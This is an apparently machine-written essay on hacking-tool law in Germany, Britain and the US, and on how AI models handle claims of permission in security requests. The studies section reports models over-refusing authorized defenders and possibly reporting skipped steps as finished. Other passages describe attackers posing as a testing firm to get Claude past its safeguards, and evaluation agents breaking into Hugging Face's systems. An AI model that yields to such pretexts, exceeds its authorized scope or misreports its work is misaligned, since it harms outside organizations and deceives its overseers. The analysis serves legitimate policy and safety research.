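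In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to take up the complaints because section 202c didn't cover what the complainants were doing. A program's suitability for crime is not enough, because its developer must have written or modified it for that purpose. The developer's criminal intention must also show outwardly, for example in how the program works or in advertising plainly aimed at illegal use. Dual-use tools are therefore outside the section, and that protected the professor and the Linux user.

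The security firm's malware probably had a criminal purpose. The court held that the firm could still obtain it, even from a dubious forum, because its clients had agreed to the tests. The court advised the firm's manager to reduce any remaining risk by documenting his procedures and the clients' approval.

The permission would not cover passing the malware on to just anyone. Under German law, a person can have the necessary intent by seeing that a crime may follow and accepting it, even without wanting it. The court thought this intent was easy to infer when someone posts malware openly on the internet and can't track who downloads it. It did not decide whether the professor had accepted misuse by his students, because his tools were legal anyway.

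This gives toolmakers firmer protection than the British list of questions, but it works only if a program has a purpose regardless of who uses it. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that a program's purpose comes from the situation in which someone uses it. The German Informatics Society made a similar point and added that security work depends on attack programs. They are right about a lot of software, such as port scanners, which look the same whoever runs them. But a program that encrypts a victim's files and displays a ransom note is hard to mistake for anything but an extortion tool, and a test that identifies only such cases is still useful.

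### Ordinary merchants and culpable help

In the United States, the CFAA bans trafficking in passwords but has no general offense of supplying hacking tools. A supplier's liability often depends on the law of aiding and abetting, which the Supreme Court examined in *Twitter v. Taamneh* in 2023. An ISIS gunman had killed a man named Alassaf at a nightclub in Istanbul, and his family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms and did too little to stop it.

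The justices unanimously rejected the claim. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) gives the Court's definition of aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing." Providing a general service that criminals also use did not meet that definition. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, Justice Thomas observed that bad actors use cell phones and email too. But Courthouse News quotes his view that courts may infer culpable help more easily when there is "a direct nexus", or close link, between what the defendant did and the wrong.

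The Court applied these principles to manufacturers in June 2025, when it unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gunmakers for supplying dealers who sold to drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces Justice Kagan's explanation that an ordinary merchant is not liable when customers use its goods for crime, even if it knows that some will, but becomes liable if it takes steps to promote the crime.

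Kagan contrasted the gunmakers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that lost in the Supreme Court in 1943. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets every month, gave him discounts on his biggest orders, and continued after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that it was supplying doctors who broke the law. The gunmakers, by contrast, sold through distributors, and Mexico had not named the dealers who broke the law. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* notes that a manufacturer could still be liable for active and culpable help.

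In March 2026 the Court went further in a copyright case, *Cox v. Sony*. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally, and a jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Court held that Cox would be liable only if it had encouraged the copying or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowing about the copying was not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says the ruling will probably make it harder to sue AI companies when their users infringe copyright. The ruling may not apply to hacking, because the majority relied on copyright precedents.

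The British rule is much stricter than the American one. In the UK, a seller commits an offense if she supplies software to a particular customer who she believes will probably use it to break into a bank. In the United States, prosecutors would normally need to show that she meant to help with the break-in.

### Who supplies what a model writes

All these rules govern people and companies, and how they apply to what an AI model writes is largely untested. Neither *Smith & Wesson* nor *Cox* involved AI output. A model can't be prosecuted under section 3A, so a prosecutor would have to show what the company or someone working there believed. That would be difficult because normally nobody at the company has read the request before the model answers it. The company then has only a general belief about its users, some of whom it knows to be criminals, and no belief about the particular user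 or script.

An AI company resembles the gunmakers and social networks in the American cases in that it offers the same service to everybody and would prefer that nobody misused it. But the Court thought the social networks had merely stood by once their platforms were running. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms "Passive Nonfeasance"?* criticizes that description even for social networks, and it fits an AI model less well, because a model writes something new in response to each request. If a user names a bank and the model writes an exploit for that bank's login page, the help is far more closely linked to the break-in than Twitter was to the nightclub attack. Justice Jackson warned in *Taamneh* that other facts might lead to other conclusions, and her warning could apply to a case like this.

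### What a refusal policy can take

A refusal policy can borrow the distinction between intention, belief and suspicion without deciding whether a model has beliefs, by judging requests on how strong the evidence of misuse is. A user who writes that she wants to ruin her former employer has stated her intention, and the model should refuse anything that would help her do it. A user who asks how to get into a shop's website, copy its customers' card numbers and erase the logs has not stated an intention, but misuse is likely. A user who asks how a well-known exploit works and gives no reason raises suspicion at most. A supplier would not break the British rule by answering him, and there is little reason for a model to be stricter when the explanation is already in textbooks. A company could reasonably have its model refuse on suspicion alone if the exploit is new and targets widely used software.

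Asking what a tool is mainly for also works well. Because the tool doesn't exist yet, the model can judge it by the features the user requests instead of the name she gives it. A "login tester" that stops after ten attempts and keeps a record looks like a testing tool, but one that spreads to other machines and sends passwords to an anonymous server looks like malware. "Mainly" is a better word here than the guidance's "sole", because almost any program has some harmless use. Features can't settle every case, since hired testers sometimes need real malware, as the German firm did. In those cases the model needs evidence of the client's permission.

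The British questions about a tool's legitimate users and installation base are hard to apply to a model's answers, because nearly everything a model writes is new and has no users. A company can instead ask how much an answer would add to what is already available. The Chaos Computer Club told the German court that the law would hardly limit criminals' access to attack programs, because they could get them from abroad. That is a good argument for letting a model explain nmap, but not for letting it write an exploit that nobody else has.

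The law also gives some support to the idea that checks reduce blame. British prosecutors distinguish between supplying a tool to a vetted list and posting it openly, and the German court recommended keeping records. A promise from the user does much less to reduce blame. One commenter on Clayton's post suggested that a hacking conference could have its audience sign a promise to obey the law, but admitted that this might be a fig leaf. Another replied that collecting such promises would show that the organizers knew about the risk.

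Brookings' *The long reach of Taamneh* raises a similar worry, that companies will moderate less if courts decide that moderation gives them guilty knowledge. An AI company that monitors conversations for break-ins will learn more about them than one that doesn't. But avoiding that knowledge is not a safe defense in the UK, where prosecutors may ask what thought the supplier gave to its users. It is an even worse basis for a refusal policy, which is supposed to prevent break-ins whether or not anyone would blame the company.

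### One buyer or all buyers

The word "likely" is ambiguous when a tool has many users, which matters more for a model than for most suppliers. A person who gives nmap to one colleague can usually conclude that the colleague is unlikely to misuse it, but a person who posts it online can be nearly certain that somebody will. One engineer who commented on Clayton's post said he was 100% certain that bad people would use any such tool he distributed. The Home Office's 50% test doesn't help unless one knows whether it refers to the chance that a particular user will commit a crime or the chance that at least one user will.

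American law mostly excuses a seller who knows only that some unidentified customers are criminals. The German court excused the supplier of a dual-use tool, but not someone who posts malware where anyone can take it. The British statute does not resolve whether a supplier is guilty if they know only that some unidentified customers are criminals.

An AI company has to judge the risk of misuse both for each user and across all users. Each reply goes to one person, who is probably honest, but the policy behind it applies to millions, and even a tiny share of intruders among them can be a large number. A supplier can be blameless toward each customer and still make many break-ins possible. The law on suppliers is mostly about blame, so the company can't use it to decide how many break-ins are too many or how to weigh them against the work of honest testers.

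For the customer portal, section 3A gives a clear result only for the hired tester. The company has agreed to her test, so a tool that helps her isn't for use in an offense. The intruder plans a crime, but a supplier who honestly believed his story would not be guilty, even though the company would still suffer a break-in. The former employee thinks his old permission still holds, and unauthorized access is an offense in the UK only if the person knows it is unauthorized. He might therefore commit no offense by breaking in, and someone who knowingly gave him the tool for that purpose might commit none either. Under a refusal policy based only on whether the user was likely to commit a crime, an AI would help him attack a company that had not agreed to it.

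The model can avoid this by treating general help differently from help made for one target. It can explain to all three how login pages commonly fail, because that knowledge has many lawful uses and is easy to find. A working exploit for this portal has only one use, which is lawful only with the company's consent. Before writing it, the model should have evidence from the company, such as a fresh token, rather than guess which of the three is asking.

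## How models respond to claims of permission: the defensive refusal study

In 2026, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, reported that the models they studied refused requests in which the user claimed to have permission almost twice as often as other requests. Security testers often make such claims before asking a model for help, presumably expecting them to make a refusal less likely.

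### Requests from a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student "blue teams" run a live computer network while professional "red teams" attack it. The organizers authorized the students to defend the network, so the researchers could treat every refusal as a mistake. An AI company studying its ordinary traffic can't do this, because some of the people it refuses are intruders.

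The study covered three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Each conversation consisted of one request and one answer.

The researchers sorted the conversations by matching text patterns. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't help" or "against our guidelines". They counted a request as claiming permission if it contained any of eleven words or phrases, including "blue team", "authorized", "our network" and "competition". They used another list of eleven terms, such as "exploit", "payload" and "bypass", to identify requests that used attackers' vocabulary.

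The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates differed much more between types of request:

| Requests | Refusal rate | Compared with | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% | Without it | 11.2% |
| With a claim of permission | 21.8% | Without one | 11.6% |
| With a claim of permission | 21.8% | The same tasks with the claim removed | 13.7% |
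| With attack vocabulary and a claim | 50.0% | With attack vocabulary only | 28.7% |

The most informative comparison is between requests with and without the claim of permission, because the task stays the same. The researchers used a prompt to rewrite the requests without the claim but with the same technical content. Refusals fell, which suggested to the researchers that the models sometimes objected to the claim and not to the task.

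Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations. Mentioning permission may mark a request as sensitive, so the model examines it more closely. Or models may have learned that people trying to trick them often begin by falsely claiming permission. The researchers argue that either way the refusals hurt defenders, since attackers can use models without safeguards. By their count, the models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems (making them more difficult to break into) and 34.3% of requests about analyzing malware, but none about reading logs.

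The researchers expect refusals to cause more trouble when the defender is an AI agent. A student can reword a refused request or do the job by hand, but an agent might skip the step and report that it has finished. Developers also tend to state in an agent's standing instructions that it has authorization, and statements of that kind were associated with more refusals in the study.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

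Campbell and colleagues publish percentages without group sizes, so the counts here are rough estimates calculated from those percentages. Between about 100 and 135 of the 2,390 requests contained a claim of permission. The models refused between 22 and 29 of those, and removing the claims changed the result for only about ten.

The 50.0% figure is even weaker evidence. The published rates fit a group of 118 requests with attack vocabulary, only ten of which also contained a claim of permission. The models refused five of those ten. If they had answered two more, the rate would have been 30%, about the same as for requests with attack vocabulary alone.

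The gap between 21.8% and 11.6% is probably not due to chance, but it could have causes other than the claims. "Defender" is on the list of words that signal permission, and it is also the name of Microsoft's antivirus program, so a student asking how to configure Defender would have counted as claiming permission. A larger share of the requests with claims may also have gone to Claude, the strictest of the three models, which would have raised their refusal rate even if the claims had no effect.

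The patterns used to find refusals have a similar problem. They include "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", phrases that a helpful answer about malware or an open port might well contain. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the patterns flagged 50%. The published agreement figures imply that about 35 of the 100 flagged answers were not refusals. Campbell and colleagues accept that their rates are upper bounds but think the comparisons still hold. That is true only if the patterns overcount equally in every group. Helpful answers to questions about attacks probably contain more warnings than other answers do, so the high rates for malware analysis and hardening deserve particular caution. It is also odd that the patterns flagged half of a sample described as random when they flagged only 12.2% of answers overall.

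The rewriting experiment avoids some of these problems but has its own. In the published example, a student asked Llama for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, for "a cybersecurity competition try-out". Llama refused. The rewritten request mentioned "a cybersecurity challenge" instead, and Llama answered. Neither version states that anyone has given permission, and a challenge is about as official as a competition. The example shows that small changes of wording can matter, but it provides little evidence about how models respond to claims of permission.

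The researchers also describe the experiment as rewriting requests the models had refused. If they left out the requests the models had answered, the refusal rate could only go down. Models don't always give the same answer twice. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three out of five runs. Some of the fall to 13.7% might therefore have happened even without the rewriting, and resending the refused requests unchanged would have shown how much.

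The study also used programs to predict refusals. One that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning ranked a refused request above an answered one about 83% of the time. Another, which used only the presence of attack vocabulary or a claim of permission, did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models evidently responded more to a request's overall resemblance to harmful requests than to particular words. This doesn't rule out a strong effect of claims, because only about one request in twenty contained one.

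The study is good evidence that these models refused people who were defending their own network, and that claiming permission did not reliably help them. It is weaker evidence that claiming permission made refusals more likely.

### What newer models do

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released many newer models. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in November on 430 tasks built from known software flaws and practice challenges. For each task, the researchers asked a model to explain a flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write a working exploit. Security experts rated how much work each proof of concept would still leave for an attacker. The researchers treated explanations and the less advanced proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky.

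The study repeated 50 of the tasks on five of the models, adding about a sentence of context before each task. In it, the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment, working on a company's security team, testing a client's systems, or running a benchmark. The responses of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek hardly changed.

The other two changed in opposite directions. Added context made Anthropic's Opus 5.5 less helpful with safe requests. The share it helped with fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on which context the researchers added, and it refused every risky request throughout. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to help with risky requests, and the share it refused fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 tasks, but a developer would want neither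 change.

For most of the strictest models, the model's own judgment of a user's claim has little effect on whether the request is refused. Saebo and colleagues found that the companies' filters, or an automatic switch to another model, accounted for 99.5% of the refusals by the seven closed models (those whose developers don't release them for download). Five of the seven refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, even when the result would have been far from a usable attack. If a filter blocks a whole category of request, a user's explanation can't change the outcome.

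The clearest evidence that a claim can make models refuse more comes from a different field. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 1,000 harmless requests about subjects such as violence and crime. The models received each request alone and after a sentence in which the user claimed to be either a defense lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court. Only the added sentence differed, so the study avoids most of the doubts about the competition data. In English, both claims significantly increased refusals in three of the four models. The exception was Qwen 3, which almost never refused anything.

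Kucherenko and colleagues then tested the models on paragraphs from real judgments of Switzerland's highest court. Asked in English to extract key information from them, Llama 3.1 refused 69.0% of the time when the user claimed to work for a supreme court and 18.8% when the user didn't. Gemma 4, which had reacted to the claims in the first test, refused almost none of the paragraphs either way. The effect also depended on language. The claim raised refusals by Apertus, a Swiss model, from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. A lawyer's authority doesn't change with the language she writes in, so the models were not responding to the claim consistently.

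Other tests found models that accepted claims too easily. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models received instructions that described the work as authorized penetration testing, and they attacked a test system 400 times with no lasting refusals. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) found that six of eight models refused at most 5% of tasks set on realistic production websites. When the researchers asked the models afterward why they had helped, many answers mentioned the authorization in the instructions.

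These results come from different models, tasks and filters, so they don't contradict one another. But an honest tester still can't predict whether mentioning her contract will help her, hurt her or do nothing. The outcome can also change while she works. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a project in which, without any change by the testers, a component for authorized testing began refusing work it had done the week before, after the AI company changed its filter.

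Saebo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents running in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was entitled to investigate an intrusion into its own computers, but the leading models refused to help with critical parts of the defense, so it turned to open-weight models that it could run itself.

### Attackers who posed as testers

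The models' suspicion has some basis. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company's threat intelligence team detected and stopped. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, explains that a Chinese state-sponsored group convinced Claude that the group was a cybersecurity firm running defensive tests. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work without human direction.

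The attackers' story was ordinary, because security firms do test banks and government agencies and use AI to do it. A genuine firm would have had an agreement with each of those organizations, but it would have opened the conversation in much the same words.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a model should judge the technical content of a request and disregard its stated purpose. The researchers asked three leading models to collect files of passwords from a company's cloud storage and then delete the activity logs. All three refused when the request had one introduction and complied when it had another, although the task was the same. Linder and colleagues propose rating a request by how much of an attack it completes, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise it supplies,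 how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users make it.

This is a sound basis for most decisions, but a model should still consider a stated purpose when it counts against the user. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that their method examines one request at a time, while the attackers in the 2025 campaign split their work into small pieces that each looked harmless on their own. A company can catch some of these attacks by monitoring what an account does over time.

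### The arithmetic of a claim anyone can make

*Agentic Security* advises testers to declare the authorized scope in the instructions for every test, since doing so "costs nothing". This is reasonable advice for testers, but an attacker can make the same declaration just as easily, so it is weak evidence of authorization.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this precise. It has a simple form in terms of odds:

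odds after the evidence = odds before it × (how often legitimate users produce it ÷ how often attackers produce it)

Suppose that 90% of the people who ask for a certain kind of help are legitimate. Of the legitimate users, 60% claim to have permission, and so do 80% of the attackers. Suppose also that half of the legitimate users hold a credential that only 1% of attackers manage to get. All of these numbers are invented, since nobody has published real ones. Among 1,000 people who ask, they give the following results:

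| What the model knows about the person | Legitimate users | Attackers | Share who are legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Claims permission | 540 | 80 | 87% |
| Makes no claim | 360 | 20 | 94.7% |
| Has the credential | 450 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Lacks the credential | 450 | 99 | 82% |

The claim slightly lowers the chance that the person is legitimate, because attackers are more likely than legitimate users to make it. This is true even though most people who make the claim are telling the truth. The credential is strong evidence of legitimacy because legitimate users are 50 times as likely as attackers to have it.

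Whether the model should help also depends on the stakes. Suppose a harmful answer does 20 times as much harm as a useful answer does good. Helping is then worthwhile only if legitimate users outnumber attackers by more than 20 to 1, or make up over 95% of the total. Only the group with the credential meets that threshold. Refusing everyone else is better on these numbers, but it turns away 450 legitimate users to stop 99 attackers.

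The same calculation works as a rule for everyone who might send a particular message. If the model gives a working exploit to all 620 people who claim permission, it produces 540 units of benefit and 1,600 units of harm. If they ask for a general explanation instead, and a harmful answer does only twice as much harm as a useful one does good, the harm falls to 160 units and the model should answer them all. The results differ because of the request, since the claim is the same in both cases. On these numbers, a claim changes the right decision only if the required share of legitimate users is between 87% and 90%, which will rarely happen.

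Credentials can leave an honest tester who can't get one worse off. Suppose a harmful answer does five times as much harm as a useful one does good, so the model should help if more than 83% of the people asking are legitimate. Before anybody has a credential, 90% are legitimate, so the model should help everyone. Once some legitimate people have credentials, only 82% of the people without one are legitimate, so the model should refuse them even though they have done nothing differently.

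The numbers would also change as attackers adapted, since attackers have more reason than students in a competition to find out which wording works. If a developer taught its model to trust claims of permission, nearly every attacker would make one. If it taught the model to treat them as suspicious, most attackers would stop. Suppose that only 10% of attackers still claimed permission, while 60% of legitimate users kept claiming it out of habit. Then 98% of the people the model refused for claiming permission would be legitimate. The safest policy is to give an unsupported claim almost no weight, for or against the user.

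This also limits how far Campbell and colleagues can interpret the higher refusal rate after a claim as a failure to take authorization into account. All their requests came from legitimate users, so they can't tell from their data how often attackers make the same claim. A model that had correctly learned that attackers claim permission more often would also have refused more of the students who mentioned theirs. On the invented numbers, though, the claim changes the probability by only three percentage points, which could hardly justify a jump like the one from 18.8% to 69.0% that Kucherenko and colleagues measured in Llama.

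### The companies' guidance to their models

OpenAI's current Model Spec treats context as evidence of what a user wants. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new part, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should affect the model's understanding of people's intentions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the advice as using what the model knows about a user without generalizing too far from it. When a request is unclear, the model should ask the user or offer a safer alternative.

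In security, this would mean that a claim of permission can influence an answer without determining it. A model might respond to the claim by explaining a flaw in the terms a tester would use, but still ask which systems the contract covers before writing any code.

One rule in the Spec deals more directly with a kind of claim that the model can't check. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's instruction that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, or the user describes it as one. An agent told "this is only a lab exercise" should therefore still act as though a real company might own the computer it is about to attack. The precaution is practical, because the break-in at Hugging Face began as an evaluation and reached a real company's systems. The exception for explicit instructions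 is a weak point, since an attacker can give an explicit instruction as easily as a false description.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is a dangerous request that comes with a plausible claim of permission the model can't check.

Anthropic's counterpart is the Claude Constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules. A model that relies on judgment can respond to details that no rule anticipates, but outsiders will find it harder to predict how much a claim of permission will count. In security, this difference currently matters less than it might, because the written guidance affects only the requests that get past Anthropic's filters. Saebo and colleagues recorded only five refusals from Opus 5.5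 itself, and all its others came from the filters or the switch to an older model.

### When context is worth more

The arithmetic is a reason to discount claims that an attacker can easily copy, but other kinds of context are harder to fake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of legitimate users can supply some piece of context but only 4% of attackers can. The share of legitimate users then rises from 90% overall to almost 99% among those who supply it, enough to justify even a risky answer.

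A pasted document is a poor example of such context because it is easy to forge. Jones and colleagues were therefore worried that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked about its decisions afterward, called for documents proving that the user had authorization.

Technical detail is somewhat better evidence of permission. A student under attack can paste in an hour of logs and her firewall settings, and an outsider would have to do some work to invent logs that fit those settings. But an intruder already inside the network can copy the real logs and settings, just as he could place a token on a website he had broken into.

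A model's deployment setting can be better evidence of authorization than anything a user types. A security firm that builds a testing product on an AI model has a contract with the AI company, a payment record and a reputation to protect. If it falsely states in the product's instructions that only its own staff can use the product, it risks losing its account and perhaps being sued. *Agentic Security* recommends recording the basis of authorization for every scan, along with the version of the AI company's usage rules that applied at the time. Such records make a false claim riskier because they later show who made it. Campbell and colleagues point out that real security teams already assign permission by role and keep records that others can check, and they want models to be able to take this into account. This is reasonable, provided the information reaches the model through a channel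 that ordinary users can't write to.

A claim can also matter because it shifts responsibility, even if it doesn't change any probabilities. If someone lies to a model to get help, most people would put much of the blame for the result on the liar. This is a good reason to take users at their word when they would bear the consequences themselves. If a student says that a practice server is hers and asks for a command that might wipe it, the model can warn her and then give her the command, because she is entitled to risk the server if her claim is true.

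The argument is much weaker when somebody else would be harmed. If the intruder lies about having permission to test the customer portal, blaming him doesn't undo the harm to the company or its customers.

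## Checking the user instead of the claim: the Anthropic and OpenAI programs

Anyone can claim to have permission, so Anthropic and OpenAI now use access programs to check the user. An honest tester then doesn't have to guess which wording a model will accept. But her permission to test the customer portal comes from the company that owns it, and both programs rely mostly on her word that she has it.

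### How the programs grew

Anthropic began with two separate schemes. In April 2026 it opened a model called Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations. It did not plan to release the model generally, because its safeguards could not yet block the most dangerous uses. In a footnote to the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised a second scheme for security professionals whose work the filters on its ordinary models would interrupt.

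That second scheme became the Cyber Verification Program. Its first application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, offered a single "safeguards adjustment" to people whose legitimate work was blocked. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes the program's next stage, when it still had one level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet model families. On October 6 Anthropic merged the two schemes into a program with three tiers, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

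OpenAI's program began as Trusted Access for Cyber, an identity check for people whose security work set off the filters on its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. By May, according to Tech Now's *OpenAI Daybreak* (2026), the program had three levels: the standard GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and a specialized model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI launched Daybreak that month and added its two current tiers, Blue and Red, on August 10, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

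The companies give different reasons for running these programs. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models "block most cyber work" because security work is dual-use, so defenders need a way around the block. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* had said in June that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model. OpenAI is more concerned about time. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) predicts that attackers will increasingly use AI at great speed, sometimes with no human involved, and OpenAI wants defenders to have the best models first.

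### Anthropic's three tiers

All three tiers include Anthropic's most capable models. They differ in what the filters let through and in who may apply, as Anthropic sets out:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorized tests of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
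| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie. An organization supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team access, Anthropic asks for more, depending on the applicant:

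- An in-house team documents its employer's security program, for instance with a current certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It names its leader and shows certified testers, public work or a redacted test report.
- An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws.
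- A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and two certified testers. It also needs a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months.

In-house teams must also confirm that "each test is authorized in advance by someone with authority over the systems." This requirement addresses the main dispute in Iowa, which was whether the signers had the authority to approve the test. Anthropic asks government teams for the same confirmation but does not list it for outside testing firms, which is odd because those firms' business is attacking systems that belong to others.

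Those firms face a separate check because approval, by default, covers only an organization's own code, products and systems, along with independent bug bounty work within the bounty's rules. A firm that wants to use Claude for clients must apply again for each service it offers, explain who operates the model and what clients receive, and have a company officer sign off. Its own staff must run the model, and clients get only finished work, such as a report. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Anthropic approves the service rather than each client, so a firm does not have to show Anthropic every new contract.

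No tier of the program allows mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request with a stated malicious intent. The ban on flooding goes further than hacking law. A shop may lawfully hire someone to flood its own website before the holiday sales, but Anthropic would not help even with the shop's consent.

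### OpenAI's Blue and Red

Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and research into new flaws. OpenAI accepts individuals only for Blue, with a few exceptions that they cannot apply for. Organizations can apply for either tier, and buying other OpenAI services does not guarantee approval.

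To join OpenAI's program, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says the check includes a government ID, know-your-customer checks like a bank's, and signals such as the health of the person's device. An outside company, Persona, runs the checks. Since October 1, individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that holds a login credential and makes it much harder to copy. OpenAI checks the key's model when the user registers it and does not accept a credential saved on a phone or in a password manager.

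After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must also turn on a switch, which is off by default, before making a request. This seems a sensible precaution, because a tester who is only drafting an email doesn't need a model with weaker safeguards.

The tier also determines which models refuse less. Blue reduces refusals only on older models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Blue and refuse less only under Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval beyond Red.

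OpenAI measured the difference in August on an internal set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or turning a limited account into a more powerful one. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removed the filters, but GPT-5.6 Sol still refused, so OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less. Blue may still be useful for analyzing malware or checking patches, since the test covered only the hardest kinds of security work.

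### OpenAI's abuse policy and the CFAA

Daybreak users must accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids them to compromise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The ban extends to dual-use work done with malicious intent, "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization." The last two grounds closely match the CFAA's wording, which covers access "without authorization" and exceeding authorized access. A tester who attacks a company that never agreed to a test acts without authorization. A tester whose scope document covers the customer portal but excludes the payment system exceeds her authorization if she attacks the payment system.

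OpenAI's policy treats malicious intent as a separate ground, so purpose matters in a way the Supreme Court rejected for the CFAA. A search like Van Buren's would arguably break the policy. The word "granted" also suggests that OpenAI looks to whatever limits the owner set, including written ones. OpenAI can therefore enforce a limit written in a scope document without waiting for the courts to settle the question left open in footnote 8.

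The wording does not define "proper" authorization, but elsewhere OpenAI limits work to systems that users own, operate, or have explicit authorization to test. It may be legal for a researcher in Belgium to probe a company's website uninvited, but she could not use Daybreak to do it.

### The account as a gate

An approved account fits Kerr's authentication test well. The AI company admits only people whose identity it has checked, and someone who logs in with a colleague's approved account is much like the former Korn/Ferry employees who borrowed a password. Software enforces some of the access rules. For example, if an organization exceeds its limit of Red Team users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose access until it is back within the limit.

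Once it has approved a user, the AI company relies largely on contract terms and purpose rules. A user who then uses the model for a forbidden purpose probably does not violate the CFAA with respect to OpenAI's own computers, because under *Van Buren* her purpose does not matter if she is allowed into that part of the system. She has still broken a contract, and OpenAI can remove her. If she uses the model's help to break into a bank's computers, she commits a separate offense against the bank, because her OpenAI account gives her no right to access them.

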